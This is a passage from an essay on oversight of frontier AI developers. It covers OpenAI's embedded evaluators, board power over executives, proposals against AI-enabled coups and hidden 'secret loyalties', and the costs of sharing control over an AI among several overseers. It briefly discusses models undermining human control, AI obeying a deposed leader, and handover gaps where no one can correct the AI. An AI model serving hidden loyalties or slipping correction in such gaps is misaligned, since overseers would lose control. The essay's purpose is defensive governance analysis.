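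OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the programme falls well short of that, partly because none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

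The terms differ between the groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. What subordinates say when a leader isn't listening is one of the best sources of evidence about that leader, and this rule could weaken it.

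Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project to check how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full findings.

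That link to the board helps because the evaluators can reach people with the authority to act. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. But the two boards started with almost the same members, including Altman, the chief executive, so a company director who lost confidence in him would be raising that concern with much the same people.

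OpenAI's history also shows that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to make the removal last. In November 2023 its directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Whoever was right, the employees' loyalty decided the result. In a company run mostly by obedient AI, the result could depend on whose instructions the AI followed after the dismissal.

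None of the evaluators has the job of watching the people in charge, but their records will still be useful for that. If a company refused two requests for access in the evaluators' first year and twenty in their fifth, or redacted more and more criticism, the board would have dated evidence that the company's leaders had become less willing to accept scrutiny. A growing need to protect commercial secrets could explain the same trend, so the evaluators should also record the reason for each refusal.

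### Limiting what a changed leader could do

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes safeguards that would make it harder for anyone to seize power with AI, whatever their personality and whenever they acquired it. It recommends that developers write rules that stop their models from helping with coups, and have several independent groups test whether the models follow them. It also recommends checking models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person's interests.

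Some of the advice is aimed directly at leaders. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from obtaining an unrestricted version of the AI. Companies should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and several independent groups should have access to the most capable systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They should avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

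These measures are attractive while the psychology remains uncertain, because they don't depend on knowing whether power changes people. But a rule against helping with coups, like any other limit on a corrigible AI, protects people only if the overseer can't remove it. One compromise is to require four of the five overseers to agree to any change to the rule, so that the AI stays correctable but no individual can remove the safeguard alone.

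### What the safeguards cost

Sharing authority over an advanced AI makes it slower to correct. The AI could do a great deal of damage in the hours it takes to gather three votes, so a single overseer should be able to order a short pause. Even a pause could be dangerous if hospitals or power stations relied on the AI, so their operators would need a way to manage without it.

More overseers also give outsiders more people to bribe, threaten or deceive. If an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of capturing each overseer, independently, the chance of capturing at least one of five would be 23 per cent, and of capturing a majority about 0.1 per cent. Majority rule therefore protects orders to the AI better than a sole overseer would, but it doesn't protect secrets, because one captured overseer can leak them.

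Shorter terms put more people in the post. Over 20 years, a single post would need ten overseers with two-year terms but only two with ten-year terms. If 1 per cent of appointees were dangerous from the start, the chance of getting at least one would be about 10 per cent with the short terms and 2 per cent with the long ones. Each dangerous person would have less time, but two years might be enough to do serious harm. Short terms therefore make most sense if power changes people, and least if the main danger is appointing someone who was already dangerous.

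Each handover is also risky. If the AI stops accepting the old overseer's corrections before it accepts the new one's, nobody can stop it in between. If it accepts both for a while, the old overseer can undo the new one's decisions or order something drastic before leaving. Replacing one of five overseers each year would reduce these risks, since four experienced people would always remain. Neither the person leaving nor the person arriving could give an ordinary order alone.
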